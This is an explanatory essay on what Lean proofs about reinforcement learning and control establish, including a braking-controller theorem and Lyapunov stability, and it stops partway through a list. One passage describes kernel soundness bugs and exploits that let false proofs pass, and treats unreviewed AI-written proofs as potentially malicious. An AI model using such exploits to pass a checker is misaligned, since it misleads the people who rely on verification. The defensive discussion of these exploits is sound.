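# Lean Proofs About Reinforcement Learning and Control: What They Establish and What They Leave to the Physical System

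## What Lean checks and what it takes on trust

Lean is a proof assistant. People write mathematical statements and proofs in its programming language, and a program checks every step of the proofs. Leonardo de Moura started the project in 2013 (Lean's developers, 2026), and mathematicians have since used it to settle doubts about difficult proofs. More recently, researchers have applied it to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and error, and to control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) proves that two classic learning algorithms converge. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (Doll and Shames, 2026) builds a library of stability theorems.

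Each of these theorems is about a mathematical model. Whether a real machine behaves as the theorem predicts depends on how closely the model matches the machine, and Lean cannot check that.

### The parts of a controlled system

Take a room with a radiator and a thermostat. The room and radiator are the *plant*, the physical thing under control. A *model* is a set of equations or transition rules that stands for the plant. Let x be the room's error, in degrees above or below a target of 20, and let u be the heat the radiator gives off beyond the amount that would just hold the room steady. A crude model of one minute is

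xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + 0.5uₖ

so that each extra unit of heat warms the room by half a degree. The *policy*, which control engineers call the controller, is the rule that picks an action from the observed state. Here it is uₖ = −3xₖ: a room one degree too warm gets three units less heat. Model and policy acting on each other form the *closed loop*, xₖ₊₁ = −0.5xₖ, in which the error changes sign and halves every minute. The *specification* is the formal statement of what the loop must do, for instance that an error which starts within 2 degrees stays within 2 degrees for ever.

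Reinforcement learning usually describes the plant as a Markov decision process. Zhang uses the finite version, which has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability p(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s,a), a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ that is at least 0 and less than 1. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the goal is to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. The thermostat can be described this way if the states are temperature bands, the actions are a few radiator settings, and rewards are highest near 20 degrees. "Markov" means that the next state's probabilities depend only on the present state and action. If the state records only air temperature, this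 condition fails in a room whose walls still hold the morning's heat.

Control and reinforcement learning start from different knowledge of the plant. Doll and Shames begin, as control textbooks do, with an equation ẋ = f(x) and a known f. A program running Q-learning, one of the algorithms in Zhang's paper, is never given p. It keeps an estimate of long-run reward for each pair of state and action. After each action, it observes the reward and the next state, then moves its estimate for that pair towards the reward plus the discounted best estimate at the next state. The difference between the fields is limited, though. Control engineers also estimate models from measurements, which they call system identification, and Zhang's theorem still assumes that one fixed p generates all the data.

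Proofs about closed loops often rely on a single function of the state. A Lyapunov function is non-negative, equals zero only at the resting point and never increases as the system moves. Under mild technical conditions, this proves that a system starting near the resting point stays near it. For the thermostat, x² is a Lyapunov function because it falls to a quarter of its value every minute. A barrier certificate is a function that is zero or negative on every starting state, positive on every unsafe state, and unable under the model to go from zero or negative to positive. If errors beyond 2 degrees count as unsafe, |x| − 2 is a barrier certificate.

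### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is a term of that type. Programmers know types as labels such as "whole number" or "text", and 7 is a term of type "whole number". The claim "ρ < 1" is also a type in Lean, and any term of that type is a proof that ρ is less than 1. A small program called the kernel checks a proof mechanically by confirming that the term has the type its author claims.

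Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026), in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, an introduction for control engineers, start with three lines:

```lean
import Mathlib
example (ρ : ℝ) (h : ρ < 1) : 0 < 1 - ρ := by
  linarith
```

The Lean code loads the library Mathlib and states that for every real number ρ, given a proof h that ρ is less than 1, the number 1 − ρ is greater than 0. The proof is by linear arithmetic. To use the theorem for a particular number, one has to supply a proof that the number is less than 1, and no such proof exists for 1.2. An engineer can state an environment contract in the same way. This contract is the set of explicit assumptions about a plant and its surroundings, including numbers, under which a theorem holds.

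`linarith` is a tactic, a program that searches for a proof and builds the term. Mejari and colleagues also prove the same fact by hand, rewriting the goal with a library lemma (0 < a − b exactly when b < a) and then supplying h. The kernel checks the resulting term either way. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that a faulty tactic doesn't affect correctness, because the kernel rejects the bad term. For the same reason, the check is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

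Mathlib is the community's library of mathematics already proved in Lean, and its size makes short proofs possible. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* gives an undated count of 220,675 theorems and 107,386 definitions.

A second example from Mejari and colleagues applies to the thermostat. For a system xₖ₊₁ = a·xₖ with |a| ≤ 1, an error that starts within r stays within r at every step. The Lean proof shows this for one step (|ax| = |a||x| ≤ |x| ≤ r) and extends it to all steps by induction. It is about two dozen lines long and covers every starting error and every minute, which no number of trial runs could do. If the radiator warms the room by b degrees per unit of heat, then a = 1 − 3b, so the theorem applies whenever b is between 0 and 2/3.

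### What remains on trust

The easiest thing to check is whether the proof is finished. People use the word `sorry`, which closes any goal without proving it, as a placeholder while they work. Lean prints a warning where `sorry` occurs, but according to its reference manual, the editor still shows blue ticks beside a theorem that depends on a lemma containing `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` checks all of the theorem's dependencies and lists `sorryAx` if any of them uses `sorry`. Lean's documentation says this axiom "can be used to prove anything".

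For a finished proof, the same command should list at most three axioms, all part of ordinary classical mathematics: statements that imply each other are equal, one can choose an element from any non-empty type, and related elements become equal when one forms a quotient. Any other entry needs checking. An engineer could declare as an axiom that the radiator never fails, and Lean would accept every consequence. An extra entry also appears if the author has Lean run compiled code and accept the answer, in which case the reader must trust the compiler too. *From Finite Enumeration to Universal Proof* (2026), a work on cryptographic hardware, relies on the kernel alone for its core soundness theorems but also on the compiler for one concrete instance. This difference matters in control because engineers usually want the result for a concrete instance.

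The kernel itself can have bugs. One that lets it accept a false statement is called a *soundness* bug, and a single one can make every statement provable because, as *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) notes, a proof of the proposition False yields a proof of any statement. In July 2026 the kernel accepted a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, because it had skipped a check on one kind of type definition. According to the *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the same file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written kernel, because of a second, unrelated bug. Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2 (2026) announced the repair on 28 July. In September, Lean's notes for version 4.34.0 (2026) reported three more ways to prove False, two in the kernel and one in the runtime beneath it, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI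 had found with the company's internal models. Around the same time, a post by the security firm Trail of Bits, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), showed the blue ticks beside a nonsensical proof that exploited a string-handling function outside the kernel.

These bugs pose little risk to an engineer who writes an honest proof about a thermostat. The July bug was reachable only by sending a definition directly to the kernel, and the three September routes all need deliberately constructed input. The risk is greater when nobody has read the proof. Lean's manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, and language models now write a good deal of Lean. Mejari and colleagues used one for their code, but reviewed the statements themselves. For high-risk cases, the manual recommends the tool comparator. A person writes the statement in a trusted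 file, and comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, replays it through the official kernel, another kernel or both, and confirms that the proved statement matches the one in the file. The July bug could get past comparator too. Since then, more checkers have become available, and the Lean Kernel Arena's *Round in progress* compares them on a public set of tests, so a false proof increasingly needs several bugs at once to be accepted.

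None of these checks can establish that a definition means what its author intended, so that has to be taken on trust. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) demonstrates this with two lines of code. Once the plus sign on whole numbers is redefined as multiplication, Lean accepts "1 + 0 = 0" as a theorem. The kernel is working correctly, and neither `#print axioms` nor re-checking the compiled files reveals anything odd.

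Subtle mismatches between what a theorem states and what readers take it to state are common. Lean defines division by zero as zero, so a formula that would be meaningless on paper has a value in Lean. Mejari and colleagues describe an estimator, measured output divided by input, that returns 0 when the input is 0, whatever the true parameter is. The theorem that the estimator is exact therefore needs "input ≠ 0" as a hypothesis. Zhang warns that Mathlib's `IsMarkovKernel` requires only that certain numbers form probabilities, not that the Markov property holds. A theorem can also be true because nothing satisfies its hypotheses. The interval theorem above places no condition on r, so it also holds for r = −1, where no starting error qualifies.

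### Proof beside simulation, testing and solvers

Simulation runs the model from chosen starting errors, so it covers only those starts, and only for the length of each run. Testing runs the real thermostat in a real room. It is the only method here that can reveal something the model leaves out, such as an open window, but it covers only the conditions on the days of the test.

An SMT solver is a program that decides automatically whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. If asked to find an error within 2 degrees whose next value is outside that range, it can report that none exists, which proves one step for every starting error at once. The induction over time usually has to be proved separately, and the answer depends on the solver's code being correct. *From Finite Enumeration to Universal Proof* compares the two methods directly. In earlier work, the solvers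 Z3 and CVC5 gave the same answers to all 363 queries, but only for the parameter value q = 5, whereas the Lean theorems hold for every positive q. Each solver also has hundreds of thousands of lines of code that nobody has formally verified. Still, solvers and Lean work well together. A numerical solver can compute a candidate Lyapunov function and Lean can re-check it, so its validity no longer depends on the solver's rounded arithmetic, as Doll and Shames argue.

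A Lean proof establishes the same result as a paper proof of the same theorem, but software checks it instead of human reviewers. Zhang lists reinforcement learning results that passed peer review and were later found to be flawed, among them a 2012 paper on actor-critic algorithms whose erratum indicates that a major result was wrong. Mejari and colleagues found a subtler problem in Lennart Ljung's 1999 textbook on system identification. One lemma says that the random noise behind a measured disturbance can be recovered by running the disturbance through an inverse filter. Its proof swaps the order of an infinite double sum without comment, and Lean would not accept the swap without a justification. They then constructed a noise sequence, e(t) = 2⁻ᵗ, for which the filter returns 0 instead of the noise. Ljung's claim still holds for all bounded noise, and with probability one for white noise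 of finite variance. The work in Lean therefore supplied a missing condition, but an engineer would probably never encounter the counterexample, because its noise grows without limit going back in time.

### Three gaps between theorem and machine

The *modelling gap* is the difference between the plant and its model. Suppose the radiator warms the room by one degree per unit of heat, instead of the half degree in the model. The real loop is then xₖ₊₁ = −2xₖ, and an error of 1 degree grows to 2 and then to 4. The theorem is still true, but its hypothesis |a| ≤ 1 does not hold for the real loop, and Lean reports no error. Similarly, *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) points out that a safety proof for a program is about a model of the program's execution.

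The *specification gap* is the difference between what people want and what the formal statement requires. With a radiator strength of 2/3, the loop is xₖ₊₁ = −xₖ, so a room that starts 2 degrees too warm alternates every minute between 2 degrees too cold and 2 degrees too warm, forever. This meets the specification, but nobody would want it. Verified software can have the same problem. Lean's developers present a theorem that, in a Lean version of the common compression library zlib, compressing data within a size limit and then decompressing it returns the original. The theorem covers only data the compressor produced, so it doesn't establish what the decompressor does with a corrupted file. The forum thread *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026) discusses an attack that could put a Lean-verified program out of service. The proofs were sound, but nobody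 had written a specification that ruled out the attack.

The *implementation gap* is the difference between the policy in the proof and the code, arithmetic and hardware that run it. If the thermostat acts on a reading that is one minute old, the loop becomes xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − 1.5xₖ₋₁, and a room that has been a steady 1 degree too warm is 3.6 degrees off after five minutes, even though the radiator and the formula are right. The same forum thread describes a second fault of this kind, a memory error in the C++ runtime that Lean programs run on. Closing the gap down to the hardware takes several tools. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), Lean's kernel checked the step from specification to design files, while separate equivalence checkers compared those files with the circuit description and the circuit description with the synthesized netlist. As of August 2026, no general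 tool existed for importing such circuit descriptions into Lean.

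## A braking controller whose assumptions are written as numbers

The thermostat theorem needed one number from the physical world, the strength of the radiator. A car that has to stop before an obstacle needs several, and a wrong one can mean a collision. Take a car at speed v and distance d from a fixed obstacle. Every τ seconds its controller decides whether to accelerate or brake. The car can accelerate at up to a, and b is the least braking it can count on, both in metres per second squared. The controller may accelerate only if

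d ≥ v²/(2b) + (a/b + 1)(aτ²/2 + vτ)

and otherwise it brakes.

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves a version of this rule safe for robots that drive along curves. The proof uses KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems in which software makes decisions at intervals while the machine moves continuously. The paper's rule has > where this one has ≥, so its robot always keeps some gap, while this car may come to rest touching the obstacle. The straight-line case is small enough to prove by hand and to state in Lean.

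### Deriving the rule

A car that brakes at b from speed v stops after v/b seconds and covers v²/(2b) metres. If the controller chooses to accelerate, it can't change its mind for τ seconds. In that time the car covers up to vτ + aτ²/2 metres and reaches a speed of up to v + aτ, and it then needs (v + aτ)²/(2b) metres to stop. Accelerating is therefore safe if

d ≥ vτ + aτ²/2 + (v + aτ)²/(2b)

Expanding the square turns the last term into v²/(2b) + (a/b)(vτ + aτ²/2), and collecting terms gives the rule. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) uses the unexpanded form for an automated car. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer) applies the same reasoning to cruise control, replacing d and v with the gap and closing speed between two cars.

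Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a = 2, b = 6 and τ = 0.1. Its stopping distance is 33.3 m. One cycle of acceleration covers another 2.01 m, and the extra 0.2 m/s of speed adds 0.67 m to the stopping distance. These distances add up to a threshold of 36.0 m.

### Proving that the car can always stop

The rule covers only the next cycle. Proving that the car never hits the obstacle requires a property that holds at the start and that every cycle preserves. The property here is v ≥ 0 and d ≥ v²/(2b), which means that the car is not reversing and still has room to stop. Assume that this property holds at the beginning of a cycle.

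The rule allows the controller to accelerate only if there is enough room for the cycle's travel and for stopping afterwards. The distance left at the end of the cycle is therefore at least the new stopping distance, and accelerating at a rate below *a* leaves more room.

If the car brakes at a rate β of at least b and is still moving when the cycle ends, it has covered s = vτ − βτ²/2, and the square of its speed has fallen from v² to v² − 2βs. Its stopping distance has therefore fallen by (β/b)s, which is at least s. The distance to the obstacle has fallen by exactly s, so there is still room to stop.

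If the car comes to rest during the cycle, it has covered a distance of v²/(2β). That is at most v²/(2b), which was at most d, so the car has not passed the obstacle.

By induction, the property holds at every decision, and d is never negative at those moments. d is also never negative between decisions, because a car that never reverses is closest to the obstacle at the end of each cycle.

A car that stops within a cycle needs separate treatment because the formula for s keeps applying the deceleration after the car has stopped, which makes the car move backwards. With a longer cycle of one second, a speed of 3 m/s and braking at 6 m/s², the formula gives a travelled distance of 0 m, but the real car rolls forward 75 cm before stopping. A controller that checked only the predicted position would fail to detect a collision with an obstacle 10 cm ahead.

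Lean might not expose the mistake. When β is exactly b, the faulty formula keeps d − v²/(2b) constant even if v becomes negative, so the inequality can be proved for a car that reverses under braking. Mitsch and colleagues avoid this by letting their equations of motion run only while the speed is non-negative. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses the car's current braking in a separate condition for a car that stops before the cycle ends. Otherwise it uses the minimum braking, even if the car is currently braking harder, because the harder braking isn't guaranteed to last.

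### The contract in Lean

The theorem below adds two features of a real controller. Cycles can be shorter than τ, and the controller sees a measured distance m, which may differ from d by up to e. Here is the statement, without its proof:

```lean
import Mathlib

noncomputable def threshold (a b τ v : ℝ) : ℝ :=
  v^2 / (2*b) + (a/b + 1) * (a*τ^2/2 + v*τ)

noncomputable def travel (u t v : ℝ) : ℝ :=
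  if 0 ≤ v + u*t then v*t + u*t^2/2
  else v^2 / (2*(-u))

theorem never_hits (a b τ e : ℝ) (v d m u t : ℕ → ℝ)
    (ha : 0 ≤ a) (hb : 0 < b)
    (ht : ∀ k, 0 ≤ t k ∧ t k ≤ τ)
    (hm : ∀ k, |m k - d k| ≤ e)
    (hv₀ : 0 ≤ v 0) (hd₀ : v 0 ^ 2 / (2*b) ≤ d 0)
    (hu : ∀ k, u k ≤ -b ∨
      (u k ≤ a ∧ threshold a b τ (v k) ≤ m k - e))
    (hv : ∀ k, v (k+1) = max 0 (v k + u k * t k))
    (hd : ∀ k, d (k+1) = d k - travel (u k) (t k) (v k)) :
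    ∀ k, 0 ≤ d k
```

The index k counts decisions, so `v k` is the speed at decision k, `u k` the acceleration that follows it (negative for braking) and `t k` the length of the cycle. The conclusion, on the last line, is that the car has not passed the obstacle at any decision. The hypotheses, from `ha` to `hd`, are the environment contract and a description of the controller.

Under the hypothesis `hm`, a sensor reading exceeds the true distance by at most e, so the controller subtracts e from the reading before comparing it with the threshold. If the reduced reading passes, the true distance does too. Mitsch and colleagues prove a rule with the same correction for robots that know their position only approximately.

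`hd₀` requires that the car has room to stop when the run begins. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) explains that no controller can guarantee safety from a state that already violates the safety constraint. For example, a car that starts at 20 m/s, 30 m from the obstacle, with brakes that give exactly 6 m/s², will hit the obstacle whatever the software does, so `hd₀` excludes it from the theorem.

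`hv` and `hd` describe the motion with a formula instead of a differential equation, and `max 0` and the second branch of `travel` handle a car that stops in mid-cycle. The formula assumes constant acceleration within each cycle. Brakes that build up pressure gradually violate this assumption, so an engineer would have to allow for the delay in τ or choose a lower b.

The hypothesis `hu` deserves the most attention because it combines a claim about software with a claim about tyres. The software claim is that the controller brakes whenever the reading is too short, which someone could prove from the program's code. The other claim is that braking then yields `u k ≤ -b`, which depends on the tyres and the road. For b = 6, Lean can easily prove the hypothesis `0 < b`, but it cannot prove that the car will decelerate by at least 6 m/s².

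The controller computes its threshold from `v k`, the true speed, so the theorem assumes that the speedometer is exact. This assumption is easy to miss because it has no line of its own. Mitsch and colleagues treat speed error in a separate theorem, in which the robot uses the highest speed consistent with its reading.

### What each number costs

Each weaker assumption makes the theorem apply to more situations and makes the car more cautious. At 20 m/s, changing one number at a time has these effects:

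| Contract | Distance needed before accelerating |
|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 6, τ = 0.1, exact sensors, fixed obstacle | 36.0 m |
| Distance reading off by up to 0.5 m | 36.5 m |
| Speed reading off by up to 0.5 m/s | 37.8 m |
| Obstacle may approach at up to 1.5 m/s | 41.2 m |
| τ = 0.3 | 41.5 m |
| b = 4 | 53.0 m |
| b = 1 | 206.0 m |

The row for a moving obstacle uses a formula from Mitsch and colleagues. Its guarantee is weaker because, although the robot never collides while it is moving, something can still run into it after it has stopped. The row for τ = 0.3 matters because Mitsch and colleagues include sensor delay, computation and actuator delay in τ, as well as the timer's period.

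Braking has the largest effect in the table. Suppose the contract has b = 6 m/s², but the road is wet and the tyres can provide only 4 m/s². At a distance of 36.0 m the controller accelerates, as the rule permits. After 0.1 seconds the car is travelling at 20.2 m/s with 34.0 m left, which is its stopping distance on a dry road. It brakes the whole way and hits the obstacle at about 11.7 m/s, or 42 km/h.

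As with the stronger radiator, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply, because on this road the brakes don't deliver the 6 it assumes. Someone who reads only the name `never_hits` could easily miss that.

A small error in b can cause a collision. If a car has exactly its assumed stopping distance left and brakes at a lower rate b′ instead of b, it hits the obstacle at √(1 − b′/b) times its initial speed. If the brakes deliver 5.9 m/s² instead of 6, a shortfall of less than 2%, the car still hits at 2.6 m/s. The theorem includes no margin at this threshold, so any error in the contract that lengthens the stopping distance causes a collision.

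Setting b = 4 in the contract makes the theorem cover the wet road. Mitsch and colleagues get the same effect with a factor for weakened braking. The brakes may deliver as little as some fixed fraction of b, while acceleration may still reach its full value. With b = 6 and a fraction of two thirds, their rule also gives 53.0 m for a fixed obstacle. Because of the extra 17 m, the car will not accelerate on a dry road at some distances where accelerating would be safe.

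With b = 1, which might suit ice, a car at 20 m/s is not allowed to accelerate if there is an obstacle within 206 m. That would make the car useless in traffic, but the theorem would still hold, as it would for a car that never moved. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also proved that their robots can reach a goal, under further assumptions such as that other moving things don't deliberately block the way. The value of b usually comes from brake tests, and a car can also check during the drive whether its brakes still meet the contract.

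### Connecting one component's guarantee to another's assumption

The braking theorem assumes that distance readings are accurate to within e. Suppose e is 0.5 m, and the engineers who built the camera system have proved that its readings are accurate to within 0.3 m in daylight. Together, the two theorems imply that the car never hits the obstacle in daylight. An assumption about daylight has replaced the assumption about readings. This is called *assume-guarantee reasoning*. Each component has a theorem stating what it guarantees if its surroundings meet certain conditions, and one component's guarantee satisfies another's assumption.

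In Lean, discharging an assumption means passing one theorem to another. If `camera k` is a proof that the error at decision k is at most 0.3, then

```lean
fun k => (camera k).trans (by norm_num)
```

proves `hm` for e = 0.5, where `norm_num` checks that 0.3 ≤ 0.5. If the camera team could guarantee only 0.8 m, the same line would fail, and the two teams would learn about the mismatch before anyone drove the car. On paper, the two bounds might sit in different documents, with different units or a different idea of where the front bumper is. Lean compares the statements exactly as written, though it can't tell whether both teams mean the same thing by `d`.

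Both teams also have to be referring to the same obstacle. A camera that reports a clear road for 100 m when an obstacle stands at 40 m has an error of 60 m. The bound in `hm` therefore covers detection as well as measurement, which makes it a far stronger requirement than a measurement tolerance of 0.5 alone. It also assumes that nobody tampers with the reading, since an attacker who controls it can make the error as large as they like. *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) uses the same one-dimensional car as an example.

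The proof is harder when two components depend on each other. The camera's theorem might hold only below 30 m/s, because images blur at higher speeds, and the controller keeps the car below that speed only while the camera's readings are accurate. Assuming each property at every decision to prove the other would be circular. A single induction that proves both properties together avoids this, because the camera's accuracy at decision k depends on the speed at decision k, which depends only on earlier decisions. The statement above isn't suited to such a proof, because `hm` assumes from the start that the readings are accurate at every decision.

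The same division of labour keeps complicated driving software out of the proof. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* studies a design in which one program requests an acceleration and a small safety controller either passes the request on or brakes instead. The proof treats the driving program as a black box that may request any acceleration within fixed limits. In a simulated run, the safety controller follows the requests for 4.15 seconds, then brakes at 5 m/s² when the next request fails its safety check.

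### Hypotheses that exclude too much

Any conclusion follows from contradictory hypotheses. If one engineer adds `6 ≤ b` from the tyre supplier's figures for dry roads, and another adds `b ≤ 4` from tests in the rain, `linarith` will prove that the car never hits the obstacle, and also that it always does. Lean accepts both theorems because no value of `b` satisfies the hypotheses.

The remedy is to give values that satisfy every hypothesis at once. For `never_hits`, one choice is a = 2, b = 6, τ = 0.1 and e = 0.5, with cycles of exactly 0.1 seconds and readings with no error. The car starts at 20 m/s, 40 m from the obstacle. It can accelerate for two cycles, reaching 20.4 m/s with 35.96 m left. The threshold is now 37.4 m, so the car has to brake, and at 6 m/s² it stops with 1.28 m to spare. All the hypotheses hold throughout, including after the car has stopped.

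Because this example uses the brakes, it can reveal a problem that an example with a parked car would miss. Suppose the theorem had fixed the cycle length at 0.1 seconds, left out `max 0`, and added the hypothesis that speed is never negative. Each change looks reasonable, but together they would exclude an ordinary emergency stop. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² from 20 m/s reaches 0.2 m/s after 33 cycles, and the equation then gives −0.4 m/s, which contradicts the added hypothesis. A car parked 100 m away would still satisfy all the hypotheses.

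Selvaraj and colleagues show that an assumption about the environment can allow even a faulty controller to be proved safe. Their controller accelerates whenever the obstacle is further away than the car can travel in one cycle, and ignores the distance the car will then need to stop. The proof, which KeYmaera X (the successor to KeYmaera) accepts, assumes that the obstacle is at least a stopping distance away in each cycle. This assumption looks harmless, because no controller could cope with an obstacle that appears right in front of the car.

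In the paper's example, the car stands still, 1 m from the obstacle. A cycle lasts one second, the car can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the assumed braking is 3 m/s². The controller allows an acceleration of 1.8 m/s². One second later, the car is moving at 1.8 m/s with 10 cm left, and it needs 54 cm to stop. A real car would hit the obstacle. In the model, however, the assumption applies again in every cycle, so the obstacle must suddenly move out of the way.

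The fix is to require the induction to preserve a property strong enough that the obstacle can stay where it is. For the faulty controller, Selvaraj and colleagues had used only the property that the car has not passed the obstacle. When they replaced it with d ≥ v²/(2b), the faulty controller no longer had a proof, but the corrected one did.

A small edit to the Lean statement would introduce the same mistake. If `hd₀` required `v k ^ 2 / (2*b) ≤ d k` for every k instead of only at the start, the proof would not need the controller. The distance would be non-negative because it is at least as large as a non-negative number.

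Selvaraj and colleagues also describe a model in which the safety controller is never tested. The assumptions about the driving program are so strict that its requests are always safe, so the safety controller could do anything. Showing that a safe run exists doesn't reveal the problem, because this model has safe runs too. They check for it by removing the controller from the model and seeing whether the proof still works. The equivalent in Lean is to delete the hypothesis `hu` and rerun the proof, though Lean's warnings about unused hypotheses often make this unnecessary.

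### Values that Mathlib supplies by default

A theorem can also hold for the wrong reason because Mathlib's functions return default values where ordinary mathematics has no answer. For example, Lean returns 0 for division by zero, as in Mejari and colleagues' estimator. Inoue (2025), in *Lean does not panic when division by zero*, repeats the usual explanation that Lean functions are used in both programs and proofs, so it is better if they always return a value. *Some Junk Theorems in Lean*, a collection of odd but provable statements, calls the convention apparent best practice. Wayne, in *divide by zero*, adds that what is good for a theorem prover may not be good for a programming language.

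For the braking rule, the convention gives a car without brakes a stopping distance of zero. With b = 0, both v²/(2b) and a/b are 0, and the threshold at 20 m/s falls from 36.0 m to 2.01 m. A lemma that covers only the accelerating cycle would still be true, because the stopping distance disappears from both its hypothesis and its conclusion. The full theorem would be false, since a car that can't brake would hit the obstacle. An author who wrote `0 ≤ b` instead of `0 < b` would therefore be unable to prove the braking case and would find the error. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, by contrast, 20²/0 is infinite, so the reading never reaches the threshold and the controller tries to brake.

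Derivatives follow a similar convention. Mathlib's function for the derivative within a set returns the derivative "if it exists. Zero otherwise", according to an older edition of Mathlib's *One-dimensional derivatives*, and the plain derivative works the same way. Let w be the car's stopping distance minus its distance to whatever is ahead, so that a negative w means there is room to stop. An engineer might specify that the derivative of w is never positive. If another car cuts in and the distance drops instantly from 50 m to 20 m, w jumps up by 30 m and has no derivative at that instant, so Lean uses 0. If w is falling or constant the rest of the time, the specification holds even though the car may no longer be able to stop.

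The danger lies mostly in specifications. Within a proof, Mathlib's lemmas usually include the conditions they depend on as hypotheses. For example, the lemma that a function with no positive derivative never increases also requires the function to be differentiable, which nobody could prove of w. An author can put this requirement into the specification by using `HasDerivAt`, which states that the function has a particular derivative at a point (Mathlib, *One-dimensional derivatives*, current edition).

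Mathlib's *Infinite sum and product in a topological monoid* gives the value of an infinite sum as the sum "if it exists, or 0 otherwise", and the lemma `tsum_eq_zero_of_not_summable` confirms this. The discounted return in reinforcement learning is such a sum. Suppose a policy loses 1 point at every step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, its return is −10. With no discounting, the sum diverges and its value in Lean is 0, which is better than the return of a policy that loses 5 points once and then stops. Discounting alone doesn't prevent this. If the loss doubles at every step, the terms still grow by 80% each time with a discount factor of 0.9, and the return is again 0. The problem can't occur with a finite set of rewards and a discount factor below 1, as in Zhang's setting.

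Mathlib's default definition of an infinite sum is also stricter than the one in most textbooks, because the result must not depend on the order of the terms. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … converges to about 0.69 when one adds the terms in order, but by default Mathlib treats it as having no sum and gives it the value 0. A theorem about returns can guard against both surprises with the hypothesis `Summable`, which states that the sum exists, or `HasSum`, which also states its value.

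## Lyapunov stability and the small-gain theorem in Lean

The braking theorem covers one rule for one kind of machine, and a robot arm would need a new proof. Control engineers avoid much of this repetition with general theorems, which apply to any system that meets their conditions. In the July 2024 forum thread *Formalization of Lyapunov's second method for stability*, Hoang asked the Lean community whether Mathlib contained the best known of these theorems. Another user was fairly sure it didn't, because Mathlib had little on differential equations or dynamical systems.

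Two years later, Doll and Shames presented a library that contains Lyapunov's theorem and the small-gain theorem, which bounds the signals in a loop of two components. To their knowledge, it is the first formalization of stability theory in Lean. LeanDojo's *Stability of dynamical systems* also defines Lyapunov stability in Lean, for discrete-time systems. It describes its numerical checks on concrete systems as empirical unless a separate theorem supports them.

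### Stability without distances

Textbooks define stability for a differential equation ẋ = f(x) with a resting point x₀, where f(x₀) = 0. The point x₀ is *Lyapunov stable* if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that a system starting within δ of x₀ stays within ε of it from then on. It is *asymptotically stable* if, in addition, every system that starts close enough converges to x₀.

The definition requires only that some δ exists, however small. For example, suppose a weight on a soft, frictionless spring takes about a minute for each swing. If it leaves its resting position at 0.1 m/s, it travels 1 m before turning back, so it stays within 1 m only if it starts at 0.1 m/s or less. Here δ is a tenth of ε. The resting position would still be stable if δ had to be a millionth of ε, though nobody could start a machine that precisely.

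Since the size of δ doesn't matter, Doll and Shames can replace distances with neighbourhoods. A neighbourhood of x₀ is any set that contains an open set around x₀, such as a small disc in the plane. The point x₀ is stable if, for every neighbourhood U of x₀, there is a neighbourhood W of x₀ such that the system stays in U whenever it starts in W.

The library treats all the neighbourhoods together as a *filter*. A filter on a set X is a collection of subsets that contains X, contains the intersection of any two of its members, and contains every subset of X that is larger than one of its members. With its variables renamed, the library's definition of stability for a filter F is one line:

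```lean
def IsStableOn : Prop :=
  ∀ U ∈ F, ∃ W ∈ F, ∀ t ∈ I, ∀ x ∈ W, Φ t x ∈ U
```

Here I is the set of times that matter, usually all times from the start onwards. Φ can be any map from a time and a starting state to a later state, and need not come from a differential equation, so the definition covers the spring, the thermostat with its one-minute steps, and *hybrid* systems, in which smooth motion alternates with sudden jumps. If F contains the neighbourhoods of a whole set, the definition also covers machines that should settle into a repeated motion, such as a walking robot.

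Doll and Shames prove that their definition agrees with the textbook one for a point in a metric space, and also for a non-empty compact set, using the distance to the set. In ordinary space, compact means closed and bounded.

The definitions can disagree for a set that isn't compact. Suppose the set is the centre line of an endless straight road, and a car drives parallel to it, 10 cm to one side. The car never gets further from the line, so its motion satisfies the ε–δ definition. But a neighbourhood of an infinite line can narrow towards zero width along the road, and the car eventually leaves it, so the centre line is unstable by the filter definition. To specify lane keeping, an engineer would have to leave the position along the road out of the state, or choose a filter made of strips of constant width.

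An empty set causes the opposite problem. Every system is stable about it, because the empty set is one of its own neighbourhoods and can always be chosen as W. If an engineer defines the target as all states that meet two incompatible requirements, Lean will accept a proof of stability for any machine.

Bin and Angeli's *On an Abstraction of Lyapunov and Lagrange Stability* (2025) generalises stability using set-valued maps instead of filters, and treats stability as a form of continuity. It also covers input-output stability, which the Lean library defines separately.

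### Lyapunov's theorem and its proof

The library's version of Lyapunov's theorem concerns a set K of states, which may be a single point, and any map Φ with Φ(t₀, x) = x at the starting time t₀. The set K is stable if there is a real-valued function V of the state that meets four conditions:

1. V is continuous.
2. V is never negative, and it is zero exactly on K.
3. V(Φ(t, x)) never increases as t increases.
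4. For some δ₀ > 0, the set of states with V ≤ δ₀ is compact.

The state space must also be first-countable, a technical condition that every metric space meets.

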